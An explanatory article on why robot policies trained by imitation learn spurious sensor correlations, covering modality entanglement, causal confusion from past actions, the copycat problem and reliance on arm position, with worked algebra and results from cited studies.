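# Spurious sensor correlations in robot policies trained by imitation

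## Why demonstrations do not tell a robot which sensor to use

A robot policy is a function that turns sensor readings into actions. In much current work on robot arms, a neural network learns this function through imitation learning. A person steers the robot through a task dozens or hundreds of times while a computer records the sensor readings and movements. A training procedure then adjusts the network until its output reproduces the recorded movements. The plain supervised form of imitation learning is called behavioural cloning.

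Most of these robots have several sensors. They may have a camera on the head or above the table, a camera on each wrist, and sometimes a touch sensor in the fingertips. Nearly all also have proprioception, the robot's measurement of its own state (joint angles, hand position, gripper opening). Each of these is a sensor stream, which research papers often call a "modality".

When one operator records all the demonstrations in one room, the robot's sensor readings are correlated. For example, whenever the cup fills the wrist camera's image, the gripper is at the same height and the head camera shows the same stretch of table behind the cup. A network can therefore match every recorded movement while relying on a sensor that is irrelevant to the task at that moment. Such a network has learned a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the demonstrated action in the training data but is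 not part of what the task requires.

*Sensing Which Modality Matters* (Yang, Romeres and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways that a policy's spurious dependence on a sensor can show up. One is nuisance sensitivity, in which the policy's action changes when something disturbs a sensor that carries no task information at that moment. In one example, a robot drives across a room while its head camera shows the route and its two wrist cameras show only floor. Objects placed in front of the wrist cameras can stall the robot, although the head camera's image has not changed.

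In the other example, the robot reaches into a shelf, and both the head camera and the right wrist camera show the target. Someone moves the target deeper into the shelf, where the upper board hides it from the head camera. The wrist camera still shows it, yet the robot stops or moves erratically. This is single-sensor insufficiency, in which the policy fails when only one sensor remains intact, even though that sensor provides enough information for the task. Yang and colleagues call the two failures together modality entanglement and attribute them to how policies mix their inputs and to the narrow range of robot demonstrations. Both failures follow from the training objective even in the simplest possible policy.

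### What the training objective measures

The example policy for much of this subject is π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA) from the company Physical Intelligence that controls two-armed mobile robots in homes. A VLA is a policy, built on a pretrained vision-language model, that takes images and an instruction and outputs actions. GR00T is a family of openly released VLAs from NVIDIA, aimed chiefly at humanoid robots. Like π0.5, it generates actions by flow matching, which is explained below.

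Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write the objective of such models as

maximise over θ: the average of log π_θ(a | o, ℓ) over the demonstrations.

Here θ denotes the network's adjustable weights, o the observation (all camera images and the robot's joint state at one moment), ℓ the instruction, and a the recorded action chunk, which is a short run of consecutive actions. Training maximises the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrator's actions. For a policy that outputs a single number with Gaussian error of fixed spread, this is equivalent to minimising the mean squared difference between the policy's output and the demonstrated action. Both objectives are imitation losses.

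This loss has no separate terms for individual cameras and does not cover observations outside the recordings. Two policies that give the same output on every recorded observation therefore have the same loss, even if they would behave very differently once a camera goes dark.

The architecture does not supply the missing information either. In π0.5, a vision encoder turns patches of each image into vectors, an embedding table does the same for the words of the instruction, and the joint state is written into the text as discretised numbers. One large transformer processes all of these inputs. Its attention mechanism lets the vector at each position take in information from vectors at other positions, so the inputs are mixed long before the model outputs an action, which is called early fusion. For movement control, π0.5 takes three cameras (forward and both wrists) and a state of 18 or 19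 numbers, with no separate setting for how much each one counts. Attention could in principle learn to ignore a useless camera, but Yang and colleagues point out that the attention weights are learned from the same limited demonstrations, so they can reflect the same coincidences.

Flow matching is the part of the training that produces continuous movements. The procedure takes a demonstrated action a, draws a random vector ω of the same size from a Gaussian distribution, and picks a number τ between 0 and 1. It then forms a point on the straight line between noise and action:

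x = τa + (1 − τ)ω.

At τ = 0 this point is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the demonstrated action. As τ grows, the point moves with velocity a − ω. The network receives x, τ, the observation and the instruction, and its training target is that velocity. The loss is the mean squared difference

‖v_θ(x, τ, o, ℓ) − (a − ω)‖².

Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, ω − a. With their interpolation, that vector points from the action back to the noise, so a program that uses it must step in the opposite direction. When the robot runs, there is no demonstrated action, so the program draws noise and follows the predicted velocity in small steps (ten in π0.5). For example, if the action is a single number whose correct value is 2 and the noise is −1, the velocity is 3, and ten steps of 0.3 lead from −1 to 2.

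In flow matching, the observation o enters only as a condition on the velocity. If an engineer gives the network the same x and τ twice, once with the intact observation and once with a camera blanked, the difference between the two predicted velocities measures how much the action depends on that camera at that moment. Ordinary flow matching never makes this comparison. As with squared error, any two networks that agree on the recorded observations have the same loss, even if they rely on different sensors.

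### Two sensors that always agree

Take a robot that must move its hand forward by a distance z, the distance to a target. Sensor A reads z and so does sensor B, in every demonstration. The policy multiplies each reading by a weight and adds the results:

command = w_A · (reading of A) + w_B · (reading of B).

On the demonstrations, the command is (w_A + w_B)z and the right action is z, so the loss is (1 − w_A − w_B)² times the average of z². The loss is zero whenever the weights sum to 1. The pairs (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and even (3, −2) all fit perfectly, so the demonstrations do not determine how much weight to give each sensor.

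When two sensors always give equal readings in the demonstrations, the starting weights determine how training divides the weight between them, and the task has no effect on the division. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and the two slopes are always equal because the readings are. If both weights start at zero, they grow in step and stop at 0.5 each. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, their difference stays at 0.4 and they stop at 0.7 and 0.3.

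Suppose that sensor A measures the target and that sensor B agreed with it only because of how someone arranged the demonstrations. With weights of 0.5 each, the policy shows nuisance sensitivity, because an error d in sensor B shifts the command by 0.5d although the target has not moved. It also shows single-sensor insufficiency, because if sensor B fails and reads zero, the command falls to 0.5z although sensor A still gives the full distance z. A hand that should travel 20 cm then stops after 10 cm. In general, the shift is w_B · d and the shortfall is w_B · z, so setting w_B to zero would remove both.

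The scale of the readings also matters. If sensor B reads 10z, perhaps because it uses millimetres where A uses centimetres, a perfect fit requires w_A + 10w_B = 1. Starting from zero, B's weight grows ten times as fast as A's, and training stops at w_A = 1/101 and w_B = 10/101. Sensor B then supplies about 99% of the command, so the hand hardly moves without it. The widely used optimiser Adam softens the effect by roughly equalising the step sizes of different weights. Both weights would then end at 1/11, and B would supply about 91% of the command. Normalising the inputs removes this form of the problem. In a deep network, the nearest counterpart to scale is probably how easily the network can extract a feature from a stream. The arm's own position is an obvious candidate for an easily extracted feature, because it consists of a handful of clean numbers that trace almost the same path in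 every demonstration.

Even when both sensors measure the target, no fixed pair of weights gives the correct command both when the two sensors work and when either one fails. The policy needs w_A = 1 to act correctly on A alone and w_B = 1 to act correctly on B alone, but with both weights at 1 the command is 2z when both sensors work. The policy therefore has to change its weighting with the current readings. For positive distances, it could take the larger of the two readings, since a failed sensor reads zero. That rule fits every demonstration perfectly, but so does the plain average, so both have the same imitation loss.

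When A and B always agree, every pair of weights that sums to 1 fits five thousand demonstrations as perfectly as it fits fifty. A single demonstration in which they disagree can rule out all but one of these pairs. If A reads z, B reads a different value z′ and the demonstrator still moves by z, then a pair of weights that sums to 1 leaves an error of w_B(z − z′), which is zero only when w_B = 0.

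### The cup that always stands next to a bowl

Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, make the same argument for any number of inputs. In their main example, a robot arm learns to pick up a coffee cup and put it under a machine. A bowl stands beside the cup in every demonstration. The teacher attends only to the cup, but a policy that locates the bowl and reaches to the side of it produces the same movements. When they trained existing methods on this task, they found that the policy could come to depend on the bowl, and the robot then could not make coffee once the bowl was gone.

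The formal version uses linear regression. Stack the recorded joint states and image values into a matrix [X Y] with one row per recorded moment, stack the demonstrated actions into a matrix U, and let W* be the weights that the teacher in effect uses, so that U = [X Y]W*. If the columns of [X Y] are independent, the data determine the weights uniquely. If some columns are combinations of others, there are non-zero matrices V for which [X Y]V = 0, and every

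Ŵ = W* + V

reproduces the demonstrations exactly. As long as the test scenes contain the same dependence, V still contributes nothing and the robot performs well. Once cup and bowl move apart, [X Y]V is no longer zero and the commands go wrong by that amount. In the two-sensor example W* is (1, 0), the learned weights are (0.5, 0.5) and V is (−0.5, 0.5). V cancels when both sensors read z, and it adds 0.5d when B is off by d.

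Dai and colleagues conclude that the learned features will fail to explain the teacher's actions "regardless of how many demonstrations the human provides". They also analyse a separate, more ordinary problem. With noisy teachers and many input features, the estimated weights are uncertain, but that uncertainty shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. For the bowl, they therefore collect a different kind of information. The teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter and says aloud what they are.

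The conclusion is a little too strong because it covers any non-zero correlation between inputs, while the algebra requires exact linear dependence. If the bowl's position varies even slightly relative to the cup's, V no longer cancels completely, and with unlimited data, training recovers the correct weights.

Suppose the correct action is z, sensor A reads z exactly, and sensor B reads z plus a small independent error whose typical size is 1% of z. If a policy outputs w_A times A's reading plus w_B times B's, its loss has a single minimum, at w_A = 1 and w_B = 0. But setting both weights to 0.5 raises the loss by only 0.0025% of the mean squared action, a difference that ordinary noise in human demonstrations would swamp. Plain gradient descent brings the sum of the weights to 1 about 40,000 times faster than it closes the remaining distance to the minimum. An engineer who stops training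 when the loss looks flat will therefore stop near (0.5, 0.5).

Black and colleagues tested the effect of scene variety separately from the quantity of data. They trained versions of π0.5 on household data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and set the length of training so that each version used the same number of distinct samples. Average performance in unseen mock homes generally rose with the number of locations, and the version with 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes themselves. They did not measure dependence on individual cameras, so the result is only indirect evidence about spurious sensor correlations. It is still consistent with the algebra, because new rooms break up coincidences between sensor streams that repetition in one room leaves in place.

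### A bookshelf with two backgrounds

Even an imperfect correlation can cause failures on a real robot. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford doctoral thesis, describes an experiment first published in *CUPID* (2025), a paper on choosing training demonstrations. A Franka arm had to take a target book from a shelf. It could pull the book out horizontally if the book stood alone, but had to pull vertically if another book lay on top, because a horizontal pull would make the upper book fall.

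The training set contained 120 demonstrations. In 60, the target stood alone before a white background and the pull was horizontal. In the other 60, the target had a book on top and the pull was vertical; 20 of these had a white background and 40 a dark one. Three quarters of the demonstrations with a white background therefore showed a horizontal pull, and a rule based only on background colour would have given the right pull in 100 of the 120.

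The training set contained 20 demonstrations of exactly the right behaviour in front of a white background, but they were not enough. In the test, the background stayed white and the number and position of irrelevant books varied slightly. The policy succeeded in 44% of 25 attempts, and it often pulled horizontally even though a book lay on top.

The remedy changed only the training data. CUPID estimates how the policy's success would change if each demonstration counted for slightly more in training. It runs the policy, scores each attempt +1 for success and −1 for failure, and uses the network's gradients to work out which demonstrations pushed the policy towards the actions it took. Demonstrations that mainly contributed to failed attempts get a low score. In the bookshelf task, these were the horizontal pulls against a white background. Removing half of the demonstrations left a more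 balanced set, and a policy trained on that set succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts (84%).

With so few attempts, both success rates are imprecise (the 95% intervals are roughly 24% to 65% and 64% to 95%), but a gap of ten successes is unlikely to be due to chance. The better policy was also trained on only half as much data.

Rebalancing depends on a correct diagnosis, and two competing methods in the same experiment misidentified the problem. Demo-SCORE trains a classifier to distinguish states in successful attempts from states in failed ones. Failures occurred where a book lay on top, so the classifier appears to have identified the stacked book as the cause. Discarding demonstrations on that basis would strengthen the link between white backgrounds and horizontal pulls. DemInf, which selects for varied but predictable motion, favoured the horizontal pulls because they were more uniform, and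 it produced almost no improvement.

CUPID has two preconditions. The 20 demonstrations that broke the correlation had to be in the set already, since reweighting cannot add a case that nobody recorded. The robot also had to fail in scenes where colour did not predict stacking, because otherwise there would have been few failures to trace back.

*CUPID* offers some evidence against relying on a large pretrained model's general knowledge to make it ignore the colour of a background. On two other tasks, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, remained unreliable after fine-tuning on the full demonstration sets and did much better after fine-tuning on the curated ones. The problems in those tasks were clumsy demonstrations and a brittle way of moving a box, so the results do not settle whether pretraining would keep a policy from relying on the wrong sensor.

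The bookshelf robot had a single camera, and the cup and the bowl can also appear in one image. In both examples the correlation is between parts of an image, whereas Yang and colleagues study correlations between whole sensor streams. The regression argument applies to both kinds, because a column of [X Y] may come from any sensor. The difference matters in practice because an engineer knows how many cameras the robot has and can blank them one at a time, but has to find a background colour before varying it.

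### Redundant sensors and spurious ones

A sensor that duplicates another can be useful. Two cameras that both show the cup agree with each other and with the demonstrated action because both measure the cup. If their errors are independent and the same size, averaging the two measurements halves the variance of the error, and weights of 0.5 and 0.5 are the best available while both cameras work. Giving the same weights to the cup's position and to a position inferred from the bowl would be a mistake, but the two situations can look identical in the demonstrations.

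Intervening on the scene shows whether a sensor is redundant or spurious. If somebody moves the cup and leaves everything else in place, both cameras register the change, but the bowl's position stays the same. A redundant sensor keeps its relation to the action when the scene changes because the task creates that relation, whereas a spurious sensor keeps it only as long as the scenes resemble the recordings.

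The two problems also call for different behaviour when something goes wrong. The policy should ignore changes in the bowl, but it should use both cameras while both are clear and rely fully on one when the other is blocked. A policy that averages two useful cameras with fixed weights still performs worse than it should when it loses one, so single-sensor insufficiency can arise even when no sensor is misleading.

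A sensor can also change category during a task. In Yang and colleagues' examples, the wrist camera shows only floor while the robot drives to the shelf, but inside the shelf it may have the only clear view of the target. Removing the camera would stop the robot from stalling on the way, but could leave it without a clear view of the target once it arrived.

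## Policies that copy their own last action

In the cup and bookshelf examples, the misleading cue was part of the scene, and the policy failed once the scene changed. A record of the previous action can mislead a policy even when the scene stays the same. Researchers analyzed this problem between 2019 and 2023, mostly in simulated control tasks and video games. Work from 2025 and 2026 on a newer type of policy found something closer to the opposite fault.

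### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard illustration. A person drives a car while a camera records the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on the whole image can match the recordings by braking whenever the light is on. The same network trained with the dashboard covered has to rely on the road, including any pedestrian on it, and it drives well, better than the first network despite having less information.

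Braking turns on the brake light, which predicts the next action because the situation changes slowly. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian, the pedestrian is still there a fraction of a second later and the driver is still braking. The pedestrian is therefore the cause of both the light and the next action. The resulting error, in which a policy treats something that merely accompanies the expert's actions as their cause, is usually called causal confusion.

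To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the observations in five simulated tasks. Two were the control problems MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot. The others were the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where a number in the corner of the screen showed the previous action. Policies trained without this added information approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies trained with it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did.

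They also reprinted results from an earlier driving study in the game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared a policy that received the car's recent path with one that did not. The policy with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove only about half as far (145 against 269) and averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely.

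### Why low validation error hides the fault

Engineers usually check a policy by measuring its error on demonstrations held back from training. This check doesn't detect copying because the last action in those demonstrations is also the expert's, which is nearly always a good guide to the next one, while at run time the last action is the policy's own.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin et al., 2020) uses the example of a car waiting at a red light. Suppose a recording has 100 moments, and the driver brakes for the first 50 and accelerates for the rest. A policy that brakes at the start and then repeats the previous recorded action is right 99 times, missing only the moment when the light turns green. A second policy uses the traffic light but misreads it in 3 of the 100 moments, so its validation score is worse. On the road, the second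 policy sets off almost as soon as the light changes. The copying policy never sets off, because it brakes at the first moment and then keeps repeating its own last action.

Partial copying causes a delay. Let c be the correct action, 0 for standing still and 1 for full throttle, and let the policy output

action = 0.1 · c + 0.9 · (last action).

On the recording, this policy is wrong only when the light changes. Its error there is 0.9, so its mean squared error is 0.81/100, or about 0.008. When the policy drives the car itself, its output n moments after the change is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so it takes 7 moments to reach half throttle and 22 to reach 90%.

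The spurious correlation therefore breaks as soon as the policy takes control, even if the environment hasn't changed. The worse policy can even do better on held-out recordings. In Pong, de Haan and colleagues found that policies that saw the last action had a lower validation loss but scored fewer points than policies that didn't.

### Searching for the right causal graph

Their remedy treats the problem as a choice among causal graphs. Each of n observed features either influences the expert's action or does not, which gives 2ⁿ possible graphs. One network covers them all. At each training step, the program draws a random vector G of n zeros and ones, where 1 means that the graph counts the feature as a cause. The network computes

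action = f([X ⊙ G, G]),

where X holds the features and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, so an excluded feature reads zero. The network also receives G itself, so it can tell an excluded feature from one whose value happens to be zero. After ordinary imitation training, setting G selects the policy for that graph.

As with two sensors that always agree, the demonstrations cannot be used to determine which graph is right, so the second stage gathers new evidence through interventions. In one version, the program picks a graph, runs its policy for an episode and records the total reward. It then fits a linear model that estimates how much including each feature raises the reward, and it favours graphs with high predicted reward in later episodes. With 30 features there are more than a billion graphs, but the linear model has only 31 parameters. However, it does not account for cases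 in which two features are useful only together.

In the other version, the program runs a mixture of the policies and finds the states where they disagree most. An expert says what to do in those states, and the program chooses the graph whose policy best matches the expert's answers.

De Haan and colleagues also examined whether statistics on the recordings alone could identify the causes. In MountainCar, the previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the next one, while the two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits, so raw correlation could not separate the real causes from the spurious one. A standard causal-discovery test measures how much information a feature adds once the previous state and action are known. Because these almost completely determine the present state, all three features scored below 0.03 bits, and the test would have rejected the real causes along with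 the spurious one.

Using reward from test runs, the method found the correct causes in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. GAIL, which trains a policy through trial runs until its behaviour resembles the demonstrations, needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. Expert queries closed part of the performance gap and required far less expert input than DAgger, in which an expert labels the states that the learner's own runs reach. DAgger needed hundreds of labels to achieve similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper.

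For the Atari games, the method first had to split each image into separate features, which it did with a β-VAE. This network compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its training encourages each number to capture a different aspect of the image. With 30 or 50 numbers per image, the method did as well on Pong and UpNDown as policies that never saw the last action, and it improved on the confused policy in Enduro. Expert queries did not work on any of the three games.

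The separation into features matters because a mask can only keep or remove each number entirely. When de Haan and colleagues rotated MountainCar's three state variables so that each number mixed all three, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with test runs and from −140 to −165 with expert queries. A robot with several cameras would need its images separated into features in a comparable way, and it would also need scored test runs.

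### Copying from past frames

A policy can infer its last action from recent camera frames, even without a cue such as a brake light. Engineers often give a policy several frames because a single image does not show how fast things are moving. But the change in the arm's position between frames largely reveals the last command. Most commands are also very similar to the one before, because a robot receives many of them during one movement. For example, a two-second reach at 50 commands per second consists of 100 commands.

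Wen and colleagues call the result the copycat problem. They hypothesize that it arises when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the policy can infer past actions from the observation history. To test for it, they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. If a policy copies, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's. This held for all six simulated bodies they tried. On Hopper, the prediction error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the policy trained on two frames. A two-legged walker fell because its right knee stayed extended, and some policies for the runner HalfCheetah never moved from rest.

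The remedy removes information about the last action from the policy's features during training. An encoder E turns the recent frames into features e, and a decoder F turns e into an action. A third network, the adversary D, is trained to predict the last action from e, and the encoder is penalized when e helps D do so. Because the last action and the correct next action have so much in common, this penalty alone would also remove information about the next action. Wen and colleagues therefore give D the correct next action as well. Features that contain only the next action then don't improve D's prediction, so the encoder can keep them. The penalty still applies to features that contain the last action, because they improve D's prediction where the two actions differ.

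In symbols, E and F minimise, and D maximises,

error(F(e), aₜ) + λ · (information in e) − α · error(D(e, aₜ), aₜ₋₁).

The middle term is an information bottleneck, which penalises the encoder for passing on more information than needed. The numbers λ and α set the strength of the two penalties.

Wen and colleagues hid velocities and external forces from the policies so that history would be useful. The rewards below are averages over five training runs, and higher is better.

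| Task | One frame | Two frames | Method of de Haan and colleagues | Adversarial training | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1300 | 1750 | could not run | 2150 | 2348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 145 | 1086 | 1780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | could not run | 671 | 4963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −68 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 474 | 1296 | 2428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 714 | 1250 | 1336 |

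Adversarial training more than doubled the reward on Hopper and Walker2d. The 2019 method did worse than plain two-frame cloning on all four tasks it could be run on, even though it had 100 interactions with the environment and adversarial training had none. Wen and colleagues think the 2019 method failed to separate the features. The extra frame raised the average reward on five of the six tasks, but copying the last action kept the policies from getting its full benefit.

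Hopper also shows that validation error can be misleading. The plain two-frame policy had an error of 0.0009 on held-out expert actions and earned a reward of 293. A version with the adversary but no bottleneck earned 683, even though its error was about ten times higher, at 0.0095.

The adversary works only if the engineer specifies what to remove. Here the engineer has already identified the last action as the problem, which is harder to do for an unknown coincidence between two cameras. These experiments also used joint positions as inputs, and Wen and colleagues report that the improvement on images was not yet significant.

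### Masking by starting-state interventions

Experimenters can usually choose how a run begins, even when they have no reward signal and cannot question the expert. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this control to decide which image features to mask. The experimenter sets the starting state at random, lets the expert act from there, and repeats this many times. For each feature, a program checks whether any starting variable is statistically related to both the feature at the first moment and one of the expert's next few actions. If none is, the program masks the feature throughout.

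One of their tasks is CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole. A coloured square in the corner of the image shows the last action. At the first moment, the expert has not yet acted, so the square's colour is unrelated to the starting state, which is where the experimenter put the cart and pole. The pole's position in the image and the expert's actions are both related to the starting state. The test therefore keeps the pole and masks the square. The same test would be useless later in the run, because by then the square, the pole and the actions all depend on what happened earlier.

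The method assumes that the causal relations stay the same over time, that the expert uses only observations derived from the underlying state, and that the expert reacts within a known number of steps. It also assumes that the probability distributions vary smoothly and that the random starts cover the whole range of possible states. Under these conditions, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, as the number of runs grows without limit, the method almost surely never masks a feature that influences the expert.

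This guarantee covers only one kind of mistake, since the test can still fail to mask a spurious feature. A second theorem shows that the test masks any spurious feature with random starts that it would mask with natural ones. For some systems, it masks more with random starts. If a hidden factor determines both the natural starting state and a spurious feature, the two are correlated, and only a random start removes that correlation.

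Masked policies clearly outperformed plain cloning on CartPole and on Reacher, a two-jointed arm. They performed nearly as well as policies for which a person had covered the misleading signal. Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the remaining gap on Reacher to imperfectly separated features, which also limited the 2019 method.

Random starts would also reveal that the bowl beside the coffee cup is a spurious cue, provided the experimenter placed the cup and bowl independently. But demonstrations collected that way would already break the correlation, so ordinary training would have less need of a mask. Random starts don't break the correlation that leads to copying, because the expert's successive actions stay similar wherever the run begins. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) presents an alternative that needs neither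 random starts nor test runs, but it requires recordings from several environments in which the spurious features behave differently.

### Diffusion policies and long histories

Many current robot policies generate their actions by diffusion, a close relative of flow matching. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these policies also copy their last action. The researchers trained a small network to predict each action from the one before, then divided its error on the expert's demonstrations by its error on the policy's own runs. A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are more predictable than the expert's, as expected if the policy is copying.

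On three simulated manipulation tasks, older regression policies, which output a single predicted action, had ratios above 1. Diffusion policies had ratios far below 1, roughly 10 to 100 times lower than the expert's. Torne and colleagues conclude that diffusion policies use past actions too little, even when given a long history.

Past-token prediction is nearly the reverse of adversarial training. The policy has to output the actions it has already taken along with future ones, so it must keep information about its past actions. At run time, the program can also draw several candidate sequences and choose the one whose reconstructed past actions best match what the robot did. Going from one candidate to five raised success by about 5% on three difficult tasks.

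The method succeeded in 70% of attempts on average across four real-robot tasks that require memory, such as moving exactly two scoops. Policies without history averaged 15%. Policies that had the history but not the extra training target scored close to zero on three of the four tasks. They missed grasps and placed objects inaccurately, whereas the policies without history lost count or replaced the wrong object.

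A low ratio does not show which input the policy neglected. If a policy overfitted its demonstrations and moved jerkily, its actions would also be hard to predict from the previous ones, and overfitting could explain the missed grasps too. The strongest evidence for overfitting comes from *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, in which Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 policies with different history lengths, amounts of data and architectures.

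In one task, the robot pushes a block to the centre of a table and then back to the side it came from. Policies with long histories often failed at the pushing when trained on half the usual number of demonstrations. When they did complete it, they usually returned the block to the correct side, so they had retained where the block started but lacked the motor skill to push it reliably. More demonstrations reduced the problem, and on a simple lifting task a long history did not hurt performance at any dataset size.

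Agarwal and colleagues also question why past-token prediction worked. All their ordinary long-history policies already predicted past actions, yet some failed. Torne and colleagues had trained the image encoder on short histories and then frozen it to save computation, and in the newer experiments this freezing contributed to the success. The 2025 study's transformer architecture also performed badly with long histories, which may explain part of the original failure. Varying the history length during training worked better with little data, and made long-history policies perform as well as the best short-history policies.

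The copycat problem is well established for regression policies. The 2025 measurements do not rule out causal confusion in diffusion policies, because a policy can ignore its last action and still rely on some other coincidence in the old frames. Agarwal and colleagues write that rigorous work on how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies "remains to be done".

Both studies concentrated on diffusion policies for particular tasks, so their results do not carry over directly to VLAs. According to Torne and colleagues, earlier work had found that general-purpose policies also got worse when given history, and many developers, including those of π0, left it out. Some newer VLAs summarise older events in language, such as a note that one scoop is done. The note contains no motor command to copy, but the policy can still infer its last action from recent video frames. Leaving out all past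 frames removes the most direct way to infer that action, but the policy usually still receives the arm's current position, which can serve as a similar cue.

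## Arm position as a shortcut

A person steering a robot arm toward a cup can see the cup, so the arm's position soon indicates where the cup is. A policy trained on the recordings can therefore infer the cup's position partly from the arm's. At run time the policy steers the arm, so the arm's position only indicates where the policy has been heading. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) describes this mechanism and compares it to the copying of past actions.

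The arm's position predicts the next action even better when the target is in the same place in every demonstration. The hand then passes through nearly the same points each time, so the policy can use the hand's height alone to determine when to close the gripper.

### One pen at three table heights

In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025), Zhao, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned π0 to pick up a pen and put it in a holder. Operators recorded 300 demonstrations, about five hours of data, all at a table height of 80 cm. The holder never moved, and the pen lay within a limited area. The policy received the arm's position and images from an overhead camera and a wrist camera, and it output hand motions relative to the current position, such as 2 cm down.

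The researchers then ran five versions of the policy 30 times at each of three table heights.

| Version | 72 cm | 80 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| With arm position | 0/30 | 30/30 | 0/30 |
| With arm position, shifted to match the table | 30/30 | 30/30 | 30/30 |
| With arm position, noise added in training | 24/30 | 30/30 | 11/30 |
| Without arm position | 30/30 | 30/30 | 17/30 |
| Without arm position, two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30/30 | 30/30 | 29/30 |

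Lowering the table by 8 cm took the ordinary policy from a perfect score to zero. A policy that has learned to close the gripper at a certain height would close it 8 cm above the pen on the lower table, and the arm would hit the higher table on its way down.

In the second version, the researchers shifted the reported arm position by the change in table height. The camera images and the arm's actual posture still differed from those in training, yet the policy succeeded every time. This rules out the new images, the arm's reach and a lack of grasping skill as causes of the original failure. The shift isn't a practical remedy, though, because somebody has to measure the height of each new table.

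In the third version, the training program added a random error of up to 5 cm in either direction to the hand's height. The policy still scored 30 out of 30 at 80 cm, so the task does not require an exact height reading. The noise helped less at the other heights, perhaps because shifts of 8 and 10 cm are larger than any error added in training.

The fourth version shows that the policy can do the task from images alone. The arm reading cannot have caused its 13 failures at 90 cm, because this version never received it. All but one of those failures disappeared when two wide-angle wrist cameras replaced the ordinary one, so the ordinary camera's limited view probably caused most of them.

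Zhao and colleagues also tried to fix the policy while keeping arm position as an input, this time with the wide-angle cameras. Success at the new heights stayed at zero after training on two tasks together and after using LoRA, which fine-tunes a policy by training small added matrices while freezing the original weights. Adding noise during training raised success to 63%. They conclude that none of these methods brought a fundamental improvement, which understates the effect of the noise.

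They also collected 30 demonstrations at each table height from 75 to 84 cm, in 1 cm steps, but success at the new heights was still only 12%. In the example with two sensors, a single demonstration where the sensors disagree can settle the weights, but that example assumed a linear policy. A neural network can fit ten table heights without learning a rule that extends to others, and both test heights were outside the recorded range.

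The researchers repeated the comparison with a diffusion policy and with ACT, a transformer that predicts chunks of actions, and found the same failure as in π0. Both scored zero at the new heights with arm position as an input, but without it the diffusion policy reached 87% and ACT 93%.

### Relative hand motions and a full view

A policy without arm position needs actions that have the same effect wherever the arm is. An absolute command, such as "move the hand to a height of 85 cm", is wrong if the table's height changes. Relative changes in joint angle are also a problem, because they move the hand differently depending on the arm's posture. If a straight arm, 1 m long, turns upward by 0.01 radians at the shoulder, the hand rises by 1 cm when the arm starts out horizontal, but by only 0.5 cm when it starts out pointing 60 degrees upward. A policy that sees the same image in both postures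 will output the same turn, but the hand will move differently.

Relative hand motions avoid this. If the hand is in the same place relative to the pen, the correct motion is the same at any table height. In the pen task, policies that did not receive arm position as an input had perfect success at 80 cm with all four ways of expressing actions. At the new heights, success was 98% with relative hand motions and zero with absolute hand positions, absolute joint angles and relative joint angles.

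The ordinary policy also used relative motions and still failed, so relative motions alone are not enough. Only the policy network stops receiving the joint readings. The robot still measures its joints, because its controller needs those readings to carry out a commanded hand motion.

The other condition, which Zhao and colleagues call full task observation, is that the cameras must show everything relevant to the task. A policy that receives the arm's position can reach for a holder outside the cameras' view, as long as the holder has not moved. Without that reading, it has to find the holder in an image. The wide-angle cameras sit above and below the gripper, and each covers about 120 by 120 degrees, compared with 87 by 58 for the ordinary camera. With only the overhead camera, the policy succeeded in 22% of attempts at new heights and 13% with the holder moved by 5 or 10 cm. Adding both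 wide-angle cameras raised these figures to 98% and 58%.

Removing the overhead camera as well brought both figures to 100%. In a harder test with the table at 100 cm, the policy with the overhead camera scored 0% and the policy without it scored 100%. When the holder was moved by 20 cm, they scored 0% and 80%. A wrist camera moves with the hand, so it can recover a familiar view of the pen at a new table height, whereas an overhead camera's image changes with the height of the table. An overhead image also shows where the arm is, so it may partly restore the shortcut that removing the arm reading was meant to eliminate.

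Across several tasks, removing arm position from the policy's inputs raised average success from 0% to 85% at new table heights and from 6% to 64% after horizontal shifts. The horizontal average includes shirt folding and taking a bottle from a refrigerator, for which operators recorded far more data (10,000 demonstrations). The shirt test moved one or both robot arms sideways by 15 cm. Success rose from 18% to 83% on the shirt task and from 12% to 78% on the bottle task, even though neither robot could carry the wide-angle cameras. As in the regression argument, thousands of demonstrations in one layout did not remove the shortcut.

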